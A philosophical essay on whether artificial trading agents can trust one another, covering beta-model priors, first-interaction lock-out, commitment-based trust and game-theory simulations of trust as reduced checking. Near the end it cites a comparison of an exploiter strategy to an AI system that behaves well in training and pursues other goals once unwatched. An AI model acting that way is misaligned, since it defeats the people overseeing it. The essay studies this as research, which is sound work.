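If the sceptics are right that there is no trust between A and B, defenders of the testing account could replace "trust" with "reliance without monitoring" throughout. B's record, the threshold of 0.875 and the decision to skip an inspection would not change, because Taddeo's definition of trust for artificial agents does not include feelings or good will.

Ferrario agrees with the sceptics that reliance is the basic relation between people and AI systems but, building on Taddeo, treats trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is. Trust is high when the user does little monitoring or is very confident that the system is reliable. On this view there is some level of trust wherever there is reliance, so "mere reliance" is reliance with very little trust. This removes the contrast that Baier wanted to explain, because Kant's neighbours, who relied on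 his regular habits and presumably never checked whether he was running late, would count as trusting him a great deal.

Taddeo studied simple programs to learn about trust in general. If what the programs do isn't trust, the testing account would have to change slightly more than its wording, because she may have left out the thing she wanted to study by simplifying. That would weaken her account of human trust but not her account of A and B. The dispute about order would also remain, because we could still ask whether A's unmonitored reliance on B has to follow evidence or come first.

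The social account has more difficulty with artificial agents. Coeckelbergh holds that trust belongs to social relations that already exist. If A and B have no such relations, they cannot trust each other. The 186 deals in Anthropic's marketplace would then be successful exchanges between agents that did not trust each other. A defender could reply that these exchanges weren't social, or that the trust was between the employees whose agents bargained. Either reply preserves the account for humans but gives up its claim about artificial agents.

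A version based on Garfinkel would lose less, because his definition of trust depends only on how agents treat one another's moves. A sceptic may still deny that following shared rules makes the agents' relation social.

### Defining trust by what it does

Engineers already use the word "trust" for relations between programs. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) defines agent-agent trust as what occurs when one AI agent relies on another's output. It cites ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which several agents write software together. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, with little checking of whether it makes sense. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust more narrowly, by how much of its limited budget an agent spends on verifying its partners. To separate trust from an agent's general caution, it compares each model with a version that remembers nothing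 from earlier games.

The broader definition counts any reliance as trust, even if the second agent can't check its input. The narrower one avoids this problem, because an agent's decision not to check is evidence of trust only if the agent could have checked. Both definitions show that the word has a settled technical use, but that isn't enough to answer a sceptic who thinks engineers are misusing it.

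One way to answer is to ask what we need the word "trust" for. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a function that is missing when people deal with AI systems. People often try harder when they know someone is counting on them, but a navigation program won't find a better route for a driver who has faith in it. B, a language-model seller, is a less clear case. If A writes that its owner is counting on the jacket for a trip, B might describe the lining differently, and an experiment could test whether it does.

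Defenders of the wider usage reply that trust has other functions too. An agent, human or machine, that questioned everything it depended on would get little done, so it is useful to have a word for relying on something one has stopped questioning. Distrust then naturally means relying on something while constantly checking it, or refusing to rely on it at all. The wider usage can also explain why a musician whose bow breaks during a concert feels more than disappointment, without implying that the bow betrayed anyone.

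Critics worry that people who hear an AI system called "trustworthy" will credit it with good will and forget to hold its makers responsible. This risk is real, but it isn't a decisive argument against applying the word to machines, because people could learn to explain the word differently instead. A ban on saying that we trust machines would also make it harder to say that we distrust them, and public distrust can usefully pressure the companies that build them.

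These considerations matter more for people than for A and B, whose conduct is the same whatever philosophers call it. But the distinction affects how the marketplace should report that conduct. If A's owner reads "A trusts this seller", she may think somebody has vouched for B's character. "A buys from this seller without inspection" gives her the same information and is less likely to mislead her.

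### Commitments without feelings

The most promising reply to the sceptic keeps Baier's distinction but bases it on commitment. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hawley rejects the idea that trust depends on the trustee's motives or good will. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Kant's neighbours relied on him but did not trust him, because he had never committed himself to punctual walks. Her account also makes sense of Judas, who broke a commitment to someone who no longer expected him to keep it.

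When agent B lists a jacket on a marketplace and agent A buys it, B's listing looks like a commitment to send a jacket that matches the description. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess similarly treats trust between autonomous agents as trust in their reliability in keeping promises. But he also says that an agent can't demand what another has promised and can at best go elsewhere. For A to hold B to its listing, the marketplace has to add something, such as a deposit that B forfeits or a rule that suspends B's account.

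Someone also has to decide what B is committed to. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) follow Hawley on trust and define an honest act as one that gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity, so what counts as honest depends on the activity. A poker player can honestly bluff but can't honestly stack the deck. In haggling, it may be acceptable for B to say that it can't go below $38 when its owner would accept $30, but not to call a torn jacket "like new". Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that the social roles of AI systems are still poorly defined, so it is often unclear which norms of honesty apply to them.

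They also hold that honesty, because of its connection with trust, applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. That would exclude most current artificial sellers. The restriction doesn't obviously follow from Hawley's definition. Companies have commitments that other companies enforce in court, although a company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. An artificial seller might also have commitments if it could represent what it had undertaken, recognise that a complaint was about that undertaking, and change its conduct in response.

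A sceptic can answer that B's commitments are its owner's, just as a company's are always those of the people who run it. This objection is strong when the owner approves each listing. It is weaker when B writes its own listings, answers complaints and pays refunds from an account it controls, because B then does most of what we would ask of a human shopkeeper who had made a promise. The owner may still be legally liable, but when a shop assistant promises to hold a jacket for a customer until Friday, the employer is liable too, and the assistant has still made a promise.

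On Hawley's definition, A also has to believe that B has a commitment. A simple program that calculates a success rate has no such belief, or anything that plays its role. A language-model buyer may have something close to such a belief if it distinguishes a seller who broke a promise from one whose parcel was lost in a storm, and demands a refund only from the first. It could recognise the commitment when it first meets B, since the marketplace's rules make every listing binding. But a binding listing gives A little evidence that B will honour it.

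## How a first interaction with an unknown agent is possible

A's best evidence about B comes from buying B's jackets, so if A waits for that evidence before buying any, it will never get it. This is the main objection to the testing account.

Suppose B charges $33 for a jacket that is worth $55 to A's owner if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and A cannot inspect it before paying. If *p* is the probability that the jacket is good, buying it yields 55*p* − 33 dollars on average, so A should buy only if *p* is above 0.6. A knows nothing about B, so it starts from the flat curve of the beta model, Beta(1, 1), whose mean is 0.5. It expects to lose $5.50 on the purchase and does not buy. But 95% of B's jackets are good, and A would have gained an average of $19.25 on each one. A's estimate changes only when it buys, so it never learns this and keeps refusing.

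A slightly more optimistic buyer does better but can still give up on a reliable seller. If A starts from Beta(2, 1), the mean is 0.67 and it buys. If the first jacket is one of B's rare bad ones, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5, and A never buys from B again. A bad second jacket after a good first one has the same effect, since it lowers the mean to exactly 0.6. In the long run, this buyer stops buying from about one in ten sellers who are 95% reliable, nearly always because one of the first two jackets was bad.

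When A wrongly accepts a bad seller, further purchases correct the mistake. When it wrongly rejects a good one, nothing does.

Taddeo replies that A can interact with B before trusting it, as Crusoe did with Friday. This answers the objection only if A can start the interaction in a way that doesn't already involve some trust.

### Inspection, escrow and experiments

If A can inspect again for $5, it is no longer stuck. At an estimate of 0.5, A makes $6 on average by inspecting first and buying the jacket only if it is good, so it deals with B on the first day and its estimate starts to change. Paying for an inspection requires no particular attitude towards B. A defender of the social account may say that A now trusts the inspector, but A can test the inspector too, for example by submitting a jacket that its owner has torn herself.

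Escrow works similarly, with a third party holding A's money until the jacket arrives safely. In *Trusting Virtual Trust*, a paper on whether people who meet only online can trust each other, de Laat observes that traders who use such services often enough almost stop feeling that they are taking a risk. He thinks this mostly removes the problem of trust, because they now have confidence in the system, in roughly Luhmann's sense. A gets its jacket this way, but learns only how B behaves while somebody else holds the money.

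A can also start without any protection if it expects to deal with B more than once. Suppose its owner wants four jackets for her family. The first purchase loses $5.50 on average. If that jacket is bad, A stops. If it is good, A's estimate rises to 0.67, and A keeps buying as long as the estimate stays above 0.6. The three later purchases then gain a total of $14.67 on average. Since A gives the first jacket an even chance of being good, the later purchases are worth half of that, or $7.33, before A starts. The whole plan therefore gains $1.83 on average. With only three jackets to buy, it would lose 92 cents.

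The lock-out therefore comes partly from treating every purchase as if it were the last. A threshold of 0.6 is right for a final purchase but too high for a first one. A buyer that follows the plan is paying for information, much as it would pay an inspector. It doesn't trust B in Taddeo's sense, since it hasn't selected B for its trustworthiness.

This doesn't help a buyer that wants only one jacket. If four buyers want one each, the first bears the expected loss and the others benefit from its report, so each would rather wait for another to buy first. B could end the deadlock by selling its first jacket for $27.50, the price at which a buyer with an estimate of 0.5 breaks even. The discount compensates the buyer for the risk but isn't evidence that B is honest, because a cheat would also accept $27.50 for an empty box.

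People sometimes start with large transactions. In May 2005 de Laat found eBay auctions about to close at $7,700 for a Steinway piano and $21,000 for a Gibson guitar. Buyers on eBay usually paid before the seller shipped. But these are weak examples of trust from nothing, because eBay showed buyers each seller's ratings and worked with a payment service that handled disputes.

### Reports and the buyer who went first

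Other buyers' reports can raise A's estimate of B before A buys anything. If A counts one good report as a fraction *r* of a good purchase of its own, its estimate becomes (1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*), which is above 0.6 only when *r* is above one half. So a report from another buyer, C, can persuade A to buy only if A already believes C to a fair degree. If A believes C only because D vouches for C, it needs a reason to believe D.

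A can stop this regress by checking C's reports on other sellers against jackets it has bought itself, which gives it evidence about C that doesn't come from another reporter. The regress is harder to stop in a new market. Jøsang and Ismail's rule gives no weight to a reporter without ratings, and nobody has ratings when the market opens, so under that rule reports alone cannot start a reputation.

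Philip Pettit thinks the difficulty goes deeper for strangers online. In Pettit (2004), *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, he doubts that Internet contact alone can give people good reason to trust each other. As de Laat summarises the argument, people normally judge trustworthiness from three sources:

- the evidence of face, which comes from meeting someone;
- the evidence of frame, which comes from seeing them deal with people one knows;
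- the evidence of file, which is the accumulated record of their behaviour.

Online, people can't see each other's faces, and a record of someone's behavior is of little use if that person can take a new address or imitate someone else. De Laat replies that trading sites have built a substitute by collecting ratings from everyone a seller has dealt with. He concedes that it is hard to get people to report bad experiences and to ensure that they report honestly. He also assumes that sellers can't easily change their names.

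Even honest reports about B depend on some agent having bought from B before there were any reports. That first buyer may have paid for an inspection, wanted four jackets, or been as careless as Taddeo's gullible bank customer. In each case, its purchase gives later buyers evidence if it reports what it received. The testing account therefore requires a first buyer, but not one that trusted B.

### Resemblance to known sellers

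When nobody has reported on B, A can judge B by its resemblance to sellers A knows. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) develop a method of this kind that they introduced in 2010. Agents learn which features of their past partners went with which behaviour, and apply the resulting stereotypes to partners they have never met.

Suppose A has bought 20 jackets from sellers who post their own photographs, and 18 were good. It has bought another 20 from sellers who use the manufacturer's pictures, and 8 were good. The beta estimates for the two groups are 0.86 and 0.41. If B is new and posts its own photographs, A can start from 0.86 instead of 0.5. If A gives this starting estimate the weight of four sales, one early failure lowers it only to 0.69, so A gives B another chance.

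An honest newcomer that uses the manufacturer's pictures is worse off than before. A's starting estimate for it is 0.41, so A doesn't buy. Because A buys from no such newcomer, its estimate of the whole group stops changing too, and the lock-out spreads from single sellers to a class of them. Agents in Burnett and colleagues' system can also share their stereotypes, which the paper calls stereotypical reputation. One buyer's limited experience could then keep a whole group out of a market, although the paper also shows that stereotypes can help agents detect unwanted bias in the reports they receive.

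Stereotypes can also bring about the conduct they predict. Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) found that when agents with stereotypes play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one player's bias can give the other an incentive to defect. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If A will treat B as a cheat whatever B does, B gains nothing by cooperating, and its defections then seem to confirm A's view. A bias in only one player was enough to determine whether the two came to trust each other.

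Judging by resemblance doesn't obviously reintroduce the need for trust. A has to assume that sellers who are alike in one respect are alike in another, but every use of a record involves a similar assumption, since B's next jacket is only similar to its last one. The method does need earlier dealings with somebody, so A can't use it to judge the first seller it ever meets. Two shops that run the same version of the same program may be more alike than any two human sellers, so the record of one may be a good guide to the other if the marketplace discloses what each is running.

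### The price of an optimistic prior

The simplest way to avoid the lock-out is for A's designer to set a higher starting value. The designer has to choose both the mean of the curve and its weight, which is the number of sales it counts for. The table shows the effect of four choices when the price is $33 and the threshold is 0.6.

| Starting curve | Mean | Jackets A buys from a seller that never delivers | Chance that A ever shuts out a seller that is 95% reliable |
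|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 1 | 10% |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 4 | under 0.01% |

Beta(4, 1) looks like a better choice than Beta(2, 1). A loses one more jacket to each complete cheat, but the chance of losing a good seller falls from one in ten to about one in 300. Beta(8, 2) has the same mean as Beta(4, 1) but twice the weight, so A takes twice as long to give up on a cheat.

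Buyers can lose more if sellers can change their names. A cheat can then collect $66 under each new name from a buyer that starts from Beta(4, 1), and $132 from one that starts from Beta(8, 2).

The right prior depends on how reliable newcomers are. If nine in ten deliver 95% of the time and the tenth never delivers, the average delivery rate is 85.5%, so a starting mean of 0.80 is slightly pessimistic. A designer who knows this rate has evidence about newcomers in general, which is evidence of a kind the broader testing account allows. The social account fits better when the market has no history and the designer picks 0.80 only so that trading can begin.

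### Acting as if one trusted

Gambetta defines trust as an estimate, but he also saw that trusting people can change what they do. He writes that conceding trust "can generate the very behaviour which might logically seem to be its precondition" (quoted in Nelms, *Trust*, 2022). He therefore thought it could be sensible to act as if one trusted someone, even when one doesn't.

According to Pettit, people who have no evidence about each other can start a relationship by trusting, because most people want others to think well of them. When someone gives a neighbour her house key before a holiday, she shows that she considers him reliable. He enjoys this good opinion and would lose it if he robbed her, so her act gives him a new reason to be reliable. Pettit calls this trust-responsiveness. People who start this way may later find better reasons for trust.

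The mechanism works only if the neighbour takes the gesture as sincere. If he thinks she is using the key to make him behave, he won't take it as a compliment. Pettit thinks people usually do take such gestures as sincere, because they tend to explain others' actions by attitude and character rather than circumstances. But strangers on the Internet know that the trustor has no evidence that the other person is trustworthy, so the gesture looks foolish or manipulative.

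De Laat disputes this, citing Jarvenpaa and Leidner's study of students from around the world who had to build a website together without meeting. In about half the groups, members assumed from the start that they could trust one another, and showed it by volunteering for tasks and replying promptly and fully to one another's suggestions. The groups that began without trust almost never recovered. This is evidence that people can begin with trust online, but it doesn't show that trust made the groups succeed, because keener students may have both volunteered more and worked better. The trusting groups had also chatted about their hobbies and families before the work began, so their members weren't complete strangers.

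It is harder to see how A's payment could flatter B. If B knows that A pays every newcomer, the payment doesn't reflect any opinion of B in particular. A rating might motivate B as esteem would, since B wants good ratings so that it can sell more, and de Laat makes a similar point about human traders. But the rating would motivate B equally if A had paid by mistake.

The beta model gives B one probability of success whatever A does, so it can't represent a case in which A's trust changes B's conduct. Suppose newcomers deliver a good jacket half the time when the buyer insists on escrow, but 65% of the time when the buyer pays without it. A should then pay without escrow, because 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.6, and doing so helps to make the estimate true. A would need some reason to believe the 65% figure, which could come from dealings with other newcomers, so even in this case a first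 interaction with B can rest on evidence.

MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As-if trust*, deny that any of this is trust. They describe a man with a leaking roof who has to pay a roofer thousands of pounds in advance for work due to be finished in two weeks. The available roofers have mixed reviews, so he has too little reason to trust them and doesn't, but he pays one and hopes. MacKenzie and Moore say he takes on a surplus risk, meaning more risk than he would bear if his trust were justified. Writers who say that people must either trust strangers or stay at home overlook this option of acting without trust. *As-if trust* also redescribes Pettit's mechanism as a double pretence, in which one side pretends to trust and the other pretends to be trustworthy, with the same result as if both were sincere.

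Their distinction separates two buyers that behave identically on the first day. The buyer that wants four jackets has an estimate of 0.5 but pays anyway. It acts as if it trusted, and its surplus risk is the $5.50 it expects to lose on the first jacket. The buyer that starts from Beta(2, 1) has an estimate of 0.67 and simply acts on it. Only the designer who set that starting estimate could be said to act as if B were trustworthy.

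MacKenzie and Moore apply their idea only to trust that people consciously decide to give. They leave aside theories like Coeckelbergh's, in which people take trust for granted until they have a reason not to. Default trust is meant to combine this kind of initial trust with later testing.

### Trust as a default

On the default view, an agent trusts from the start and stops when it has a reason to. Weckert's description of human trust, in which people act first and evaluate later, fits this pattern. This reverses Taddeo's order, but evaluation still takes place.

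A could follow Weckert and buy five jackets from each newcomer before calculating anything. Starting from the flat curve, it would then shut out a 95% reliable seller only about 2% of the time. But a seller that sent five empty boxes would take $165 before A reacted, whereas people who trust by default notice an empty box at once. Postponing evaluation is sensible only for an agent that can recognise when something has gone wrong, and the default view needs an account of how the agent does this.

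The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker offers part of an explanation. The chapter *Trust in Future IT Environments* describes her idea of "zones of default trust", places or communities where people cooperate without first assessing each other. They feel fairly safe there, although they know they could be harmed, because they know what is normal and can tell when something is out of place. Walker also describes diffuse trust, which isn't directed at anyone in particular. Someone who walks down a street without worrying relies on everyone there to follow countless norms, many of which come to mind only when somebody breaks them.

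Buechner (2013), in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, argues that a trustor has to leave problems for the trustee to deal with as they arise, because planning for them all would take too much computation. If thirty different things could each go wrong with a delivery, there are more than a billion combinations, and the trustor can't plan for each one. Buechner concludes that saving resources is an essential feature of trust. He then asks whether the saving disappears if the trustor must first establish that the trustee is trustworthy, since this might require all the calculations that trust was meant to avoid.

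If seller B has made 18 good sales out of 20, buyer A has evidence that B copes with whatever usually goes wrong, and A can use this evidence without listing the possible problems. An unknown seller has no such record, so Buechner's worry is more serious in that case. But his own solution depends on a similar capacity because, as he points out, "if something were wrong, I would know" is a good reason for calm only if the agent can detect what is wrong. A person on a familiar street has learned what is normal there, but a buyer agent in its first marketplace has to get this knowledge from its designer or its training.

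With Herman Tavani, Buechner built some of Walker's ideas into a model of trust that they apply to artificial agents as well as people. It has five conditions:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do something.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's expectation can be mistaken.
5. After the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

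Having a normative expectation means expecting something of someone, as Chen put it. Buechner stresses that neither a normative expectation nor a prediction implies the other. A can predict that B will send a good jacket without thinking that B owes it one, and A can think that B owes it a good jacket while predicting that B will cheat.

This independence makes a normative default possible at a first meeting. A doesn't need a record to expect honest dealing of B, because the expectation comes from the norms of the marketplace. For the same reason, A can't use this expectation to decide whether to pay. A buyer with an estimate of 0.3 may be fully entitled to a good jacket but should still walk away. This kind of default trust therefore doesn't solve the lock-out unless A also makes a favourable prediction.

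In *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust* (2025), a later paper about artificial agents, Buechner argues that a prediction isn't enough either. Suppose Jack has done a task every time Jill asked, and she knows nothing else about him. He may have done it only because he felt like it, and next time he may not. Buechner concludes that Jill shouldn't trust him on his record alone, and that Jack must also be responsible for the task and know that he is. The example shows that Jack's record doesn't oblige him to help Jill. It is less convincing as an argument about what he will do, since someone who has felt like helping 50 times in a row will probably feel like it again. Buechner also admits that Jack could be responsible for the task and still be unable to do it.

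The same paper casts doubt on whether A and B can meet the model's conditions. Buechner argues that artificial agents have no self and can't take a first-person point of view. Such an agent could process the sentence "the buyer expects honesty of the seller" but couldn't know that it was the buyer. If he is right, A has no normative expectations of its own. But his argument is about what A can understand, and a program can treat a broken listing as grounds for a complaint whether or not it understands that it is the buyer.

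*Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016) suggests a more modest default. People who meet a robot in an institution they trust may assume that the institution has tested it, and so trust the robot from the beginning. Strictly speaking, they rely on the institution to take responsibility for its machines. A marketplace could create the same kind of default trust by testing seller programs before admitting them and compensating buyers when one fails. A could then buy from B on the first day without an inspection. Although B has no history with any buyer, A's default trust would still result from testing, done by the marketplace instead of A.

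### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh rejects this middle position because a default is still an option that someone can change. Whoever can change it stands outside the relation, like a user who reviews a program's settings and leaves them alone. On his view, people don't stand outside their basic trust in this way, because they already live within it when they start to consider whom to trust.

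The reply is strong against Weckert if his trustors choose to put off evaluating people. It is weaker against Walker, because her pedestrians never chose to feel safe on their street, and an assault might destroy that feeling whether they wanted it to or not. People can lose things they never chose, such as a regional accent after moving away. Coeckelbergh's objection may depend on taking the word "default" in its computing sense.

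The computing sense of "default" is the correct one for A. Its designer chose Beta(2, 1) and could replace it with Beta(1, 2), after which A would never buy from a newcomer. But unless the designer has also given A the power to adjust its prior, A can't change its starting value, just as a pedestrian can't decide to find a familiar street alarming. So the designer can choose the default but A has to start from it, and neither of Coeckelbergh's two approaches describes both of them well.

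### Trust or only a number

A buyer that starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees one good sale also reaches Beta(2, 1). By starting A at Beta(2, 1), its designer has credited B with a good jacket sale that never happened. If A stores only the two parameters, it has no record of whether the sale was real, so it will make the same purchases and give up after the same failures as a buyer that saw a real one.

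The two buyers trust B equally under Gambetta's definition, because their estimates are equal and high enough to act on. Under Taddeo's, only the buyer with the real sale can trust B. Her view has some basis, since a forged receipt doesn't show that anyone paid, even if it matches a genuine one word for word. But it makes A's trust in B depend on where A's estimate came from, which A may be unable to find out.

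Buechner cites the philosophers Trudy Govier and Karen Jones, who hold that people who trust someone tend to interpret that person's actions favourably. A heavy prior can partly reproduce this effect. Two failures lower the mean of Beta(4, 1) from 0.80 to 0.57 but lower the mean of Beta(40, 10) only from 0.80 to 0.77, so the second buyer stays with B after both failures.

The resemblance is limited, because the heavy prior discounts every failure by the same amount. A friend who gives someone the benefit of the doubt looks for an innocent explanation and may become much more suspicious when there isn't one. A could do something similar if it asked B why the parcel was late, checked the answer against the weather, and counted the failure only if the answer was false. A language-model buyer might manage this, but that ability is separate from the prior. Expecting honesty of B and showing B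 that A is counting on it are also separate from the prior.

Without these additions, an optimistic prior is trust only in Gambetta's sense, but it is enough for a first deal. A buys from the unknown seller because 0.67 is more than 0.6, the same reason it would buy from a familiar one.

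## What simulated populations of agents show

A designer who starts A at Beta(2, 1) makes A willing to buy before it meets any seller. Simulations can leave out that initial willingness by giving the agents only some moves, a payoff for each outcome and a way to change their behaviour. The modeller then sees whether the agents come to depend on one another.

### Cooperation without trust

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asked how self-interested players could come to cooperate when no authority makes them. He used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

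Axelrod invited people to enter programs in two tournaments, which drew 14 and 62 entries. Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A partner that defects against it gains 2 points at once but loses points later. With these payoffs, defecting against Tit for Tat never raises the partner's expected total score if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds, which means an average game of at least three rounds.

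In an article adapted from the book, Axelrod writes that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". His example is the western front in the First World War, where soldiers often defied their commanders' orders and left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each side could punish the other.

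Besides durability, Tit for Tat needs some games with others like itself. A lone Tit for Tat player among constant defectors loses the first round of every game and never recovers the loss. If games last ten rounds on average, Tit for Tat earns more than the defectors around it once about 5% of its games are with other Tit for Tat players.

Tit for Tat doesn't trust its partner in Taddeo's sense, because it monitors every move the partner makes. But it cooperates on the first move, when it has no information about the partner, and a defender of the social account could call that trust. Like A's first purchase when its owner wants four jackets, the move risks a small loss for later gains. It doesn't require any opinion of the partner. Axelrod points out that such a strategy can spread through selection without any player knowing why it works.

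### Trust as checking less

Tit for Tat learns what its partner did without giving up any payoff, whereas agent A has to give up some to inspect its partner. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) include this loss and define trust as reduced monitoring, drawing partly on Taddeo's account. This separates trust from cooperation, since an agent can cooperate while checking everything its partner does. The definition also applies to agents whose internal workings nobody can interpret, because an observer only has to see whether they check.

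Their model has five strategies:

- Two never check. One always cooperates and the other always defects.
- Tit for Tat checks in every round.
- The trusting strategy starts as Tit for Tat. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, it keeps cooperating and checks only one round in four. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to Tit for Tat for good.
- The exploiter cooperates until it has earned the same degree of trust, then always defects.

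A round of mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, mutual defection gives 0, and each check subtracts 0.25. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, Tit for Tat therefore averages 0.75 points a round and the trusting strategy averages 0.93.

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 agents. Two agents compare their average payoffs, and one copies the other with a probability that rises with the difference. The effect is weak, since an agent copies a partner that earns a full point more per round only 52.5% of the time, but small advantages add up over many comparisons. A single trusting agent in a population of Tit for Tat players has a 2.1% chance that its strategy will eventually take over, compared with 0.4% for a single Tit for Tat player among trusting agents. Either would have a 1% chance if payoffs did not affect copying.

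Agents occasionally try a new strategy at random. Perret and colleagues assume this happens so rarely that the whole population nearly always uses the same strategy. The frequency they report for a strategy is therefore the share of time that the population uses it. They calculated these frequencies for three kinds of game.

| Game | When defecting pays | Who cooperates when checks cost 0.25 | Effect of adding the trusting strategy and the exploiter |
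|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always | Mostly trusting agents | More cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Only against a cooperator | Trusting agents and unconditional cooperators | Little change unless the temptation to defect is high |
| Stag hunt | Only against a defector | Trusting agents and unconditional cooperators | No increase unless agents make mistakes |

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust spreads most when each check lowers an agent's payoff by a moderate amount. When checks don't lower the payoff, Tit for Tat does about as well as the trusting strategy, and when they lower it a lot, constant defection is the most common outcome. Unconditional cooperators never check, so they would earn more than trusting agents if everyone cooperated, but they almost never last because any defector can exploit them.

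In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, cooperation can spread without trust. Tit for Tat helps cooperation start, and then unconditional cooperators, which spend no effort on checking, take over. Whether this counts as cooperation without trust depends on the definition. Unconditional cooperators rely on their partners from the first round without checking them, like Taddeo's gullible bank customer. Perret and colleagues don't count them as trusting, because they measure trust by the frequency of strategies that monitor partners less after good conduct.

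The result for the stag hunt changes when agents sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Between two Tit for Tat players, one accidental defection starts a series of retaliations. A trusting agent misses three out of four such accidents because it checks its partner's moves less often, so cooperation continues. With these errors, trust increases cooperation in all three games, most of all in the prisoner's dilemma when agents err in 2–3% of their moves. Checking less therefore has a benefit besides saving resources, although the agent is missing its partner's lapses rather than excusing them.

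### When it pays to stop

How much an agent should check its partner depends on the price of checking. Suppose A has ten purchases left to make from B, which has been honest so far. A gains $10 from an honest delivery and loses $10 on a dishonest one. A can discover cheating only by checking a delivery, and it stops buying if it finds any. There is a 10% chance that B will cheat on every delivery from now on.

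If B has turned dishonest, A loses $10 when it checks every delivery, about $38 on average when it checks one in four, and $100 when it never checks. If B is still honest, A pays for ten checks, two or three, or none, respectively. Weighting these costs by the probability that B is dishonest or honest gives the second row of the table.

| Chance that B has turned dishonest | Check every delivery if a check costs | Check one in four if a check costs | Stop checking if a check costs |
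|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | less than $0.08 | $0.08 to $0.50 | more than $0.50 |
| 10% | less than $0.41 | $0.41 to $2.66 | more than $2.66 |

When A has a better opinion of B, A should start checking less at a lower price per check, which agrees with the direction of Burgess's formula. The number of purchases matters too. With fifty purchases left and a 10% chance that B is dishonest, checking one delivery in four is the best of the three policies if a check costs between 9 cents and $4.05. Occasional checks limit the loss to about four bad deliveries however long the relationship lasts, while an agent that has stopped checking can lose on all fifty. This helps explain why a strategy that keeps checking occasionally does well in long games.

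### When others exploit trust

The trusting strategy and the exploiter come from an earlier paper, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which studied them in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 2 points and its victim loses 1. In that game, the trusting strategy was the most common one when an agent lost between 0 and 0.3 points for each check it made.

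The exploiter's success depends mainly on how often trusting agents check. The table applies the paper's payoff formulas to a 50-round game in which each check reduces an agent's payoff by 0.25.

| How often a trusting agent checks after three good rounds | Total for a trusting agent paired with another | Total for an exploiter paired with a trusting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 4 | 46.3 | 10.3 |
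| 1 round in 25 | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| 1 round in 100 | 49.1 | 77.5 |

When trusting agents check one round in four, an exploiter defects about four times and then loses a partner who would have cooperated for the rest of the game. Exploitation earns more than honesty once trusting agents check less than about once in 29 rounds. But reducing checks from one round in 25 to one in 100 gains trusting agents only 0.3 points over the whole game.

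Han and colleagues found the same pattern in the population as a whole, where the trusting strategy was most common at an intermediate rate of checking. When checks lowered an agent's payoff only slightly and trusting agents rarely made them, adding the two trust-based strategies reduced cooperation. Tit for Tat, which checks every round, would have prevented the exploitation on its own.

Exploiters also prevailed in short games with very high stakes (20 rounds and 1,000 times the usual payoffs). Han and colleagues explain that the gain from one betrayal is then hard to make up through later cooperation. But in their model, higher stakes also make agents much more likely to copy whoever earns more, so the result may partly reflect stronger imitation. The model also puts the trusting strategy at a disadvantage, because the exploiter knows exactly when its partner stops checking every round.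 A real seller would have to guess when a buyer stops, and the buyer could keep that secret. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and developers, who decide whether to make it safe. Making a system safe takes 0.5 points from a developer, while the penalty for an unsafe one is only 0.1, so the penalty alone isn't enough to make developers choose safety.

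In a very large population, the outcome depended on how much each check reduced a user's payoff. When the reduction was small, all developers soon made safe systems. When it was 0.5, users who never checked became common, developers began to cut corners, more watchful users replaced the careless ones, and the cycle started again. When it was 1, careless users dominated for a while, developers exploited them, and in the end hardly anyone adopted the technology.

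In these cycles, unlike in a single pair of agents, a user who never checks is safe only because other users do, and each user saves money by leaving the checking to them. When Bashir and colleagues had agents learn from their own payoffs instead of imitating others, several strategies coexisted, and a small share of watchful users was often enough to keep developers making safe systems. Safe development also survived at higher checking costs than it did under imitation. When the agents experimented a lot at random, 56% of developers still made safe systems even though a check cost 2 points, half the value of a safe system to its user.

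### Agents that learn from their own payoffs

Learning agents can escape the lock-out that kept A from ever buying at $33. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, simulated agents playing the trust game, in which a trustor decides how much money to send to a trustee. The money multiplies on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. Only the trustor learned, and the trustee's behaviour was fixed. Like A, the trustor started from the flat beta curve. But it drew a value at random from the curve for each possible amount and acted as if those values were correct, instead of acting on the mean.

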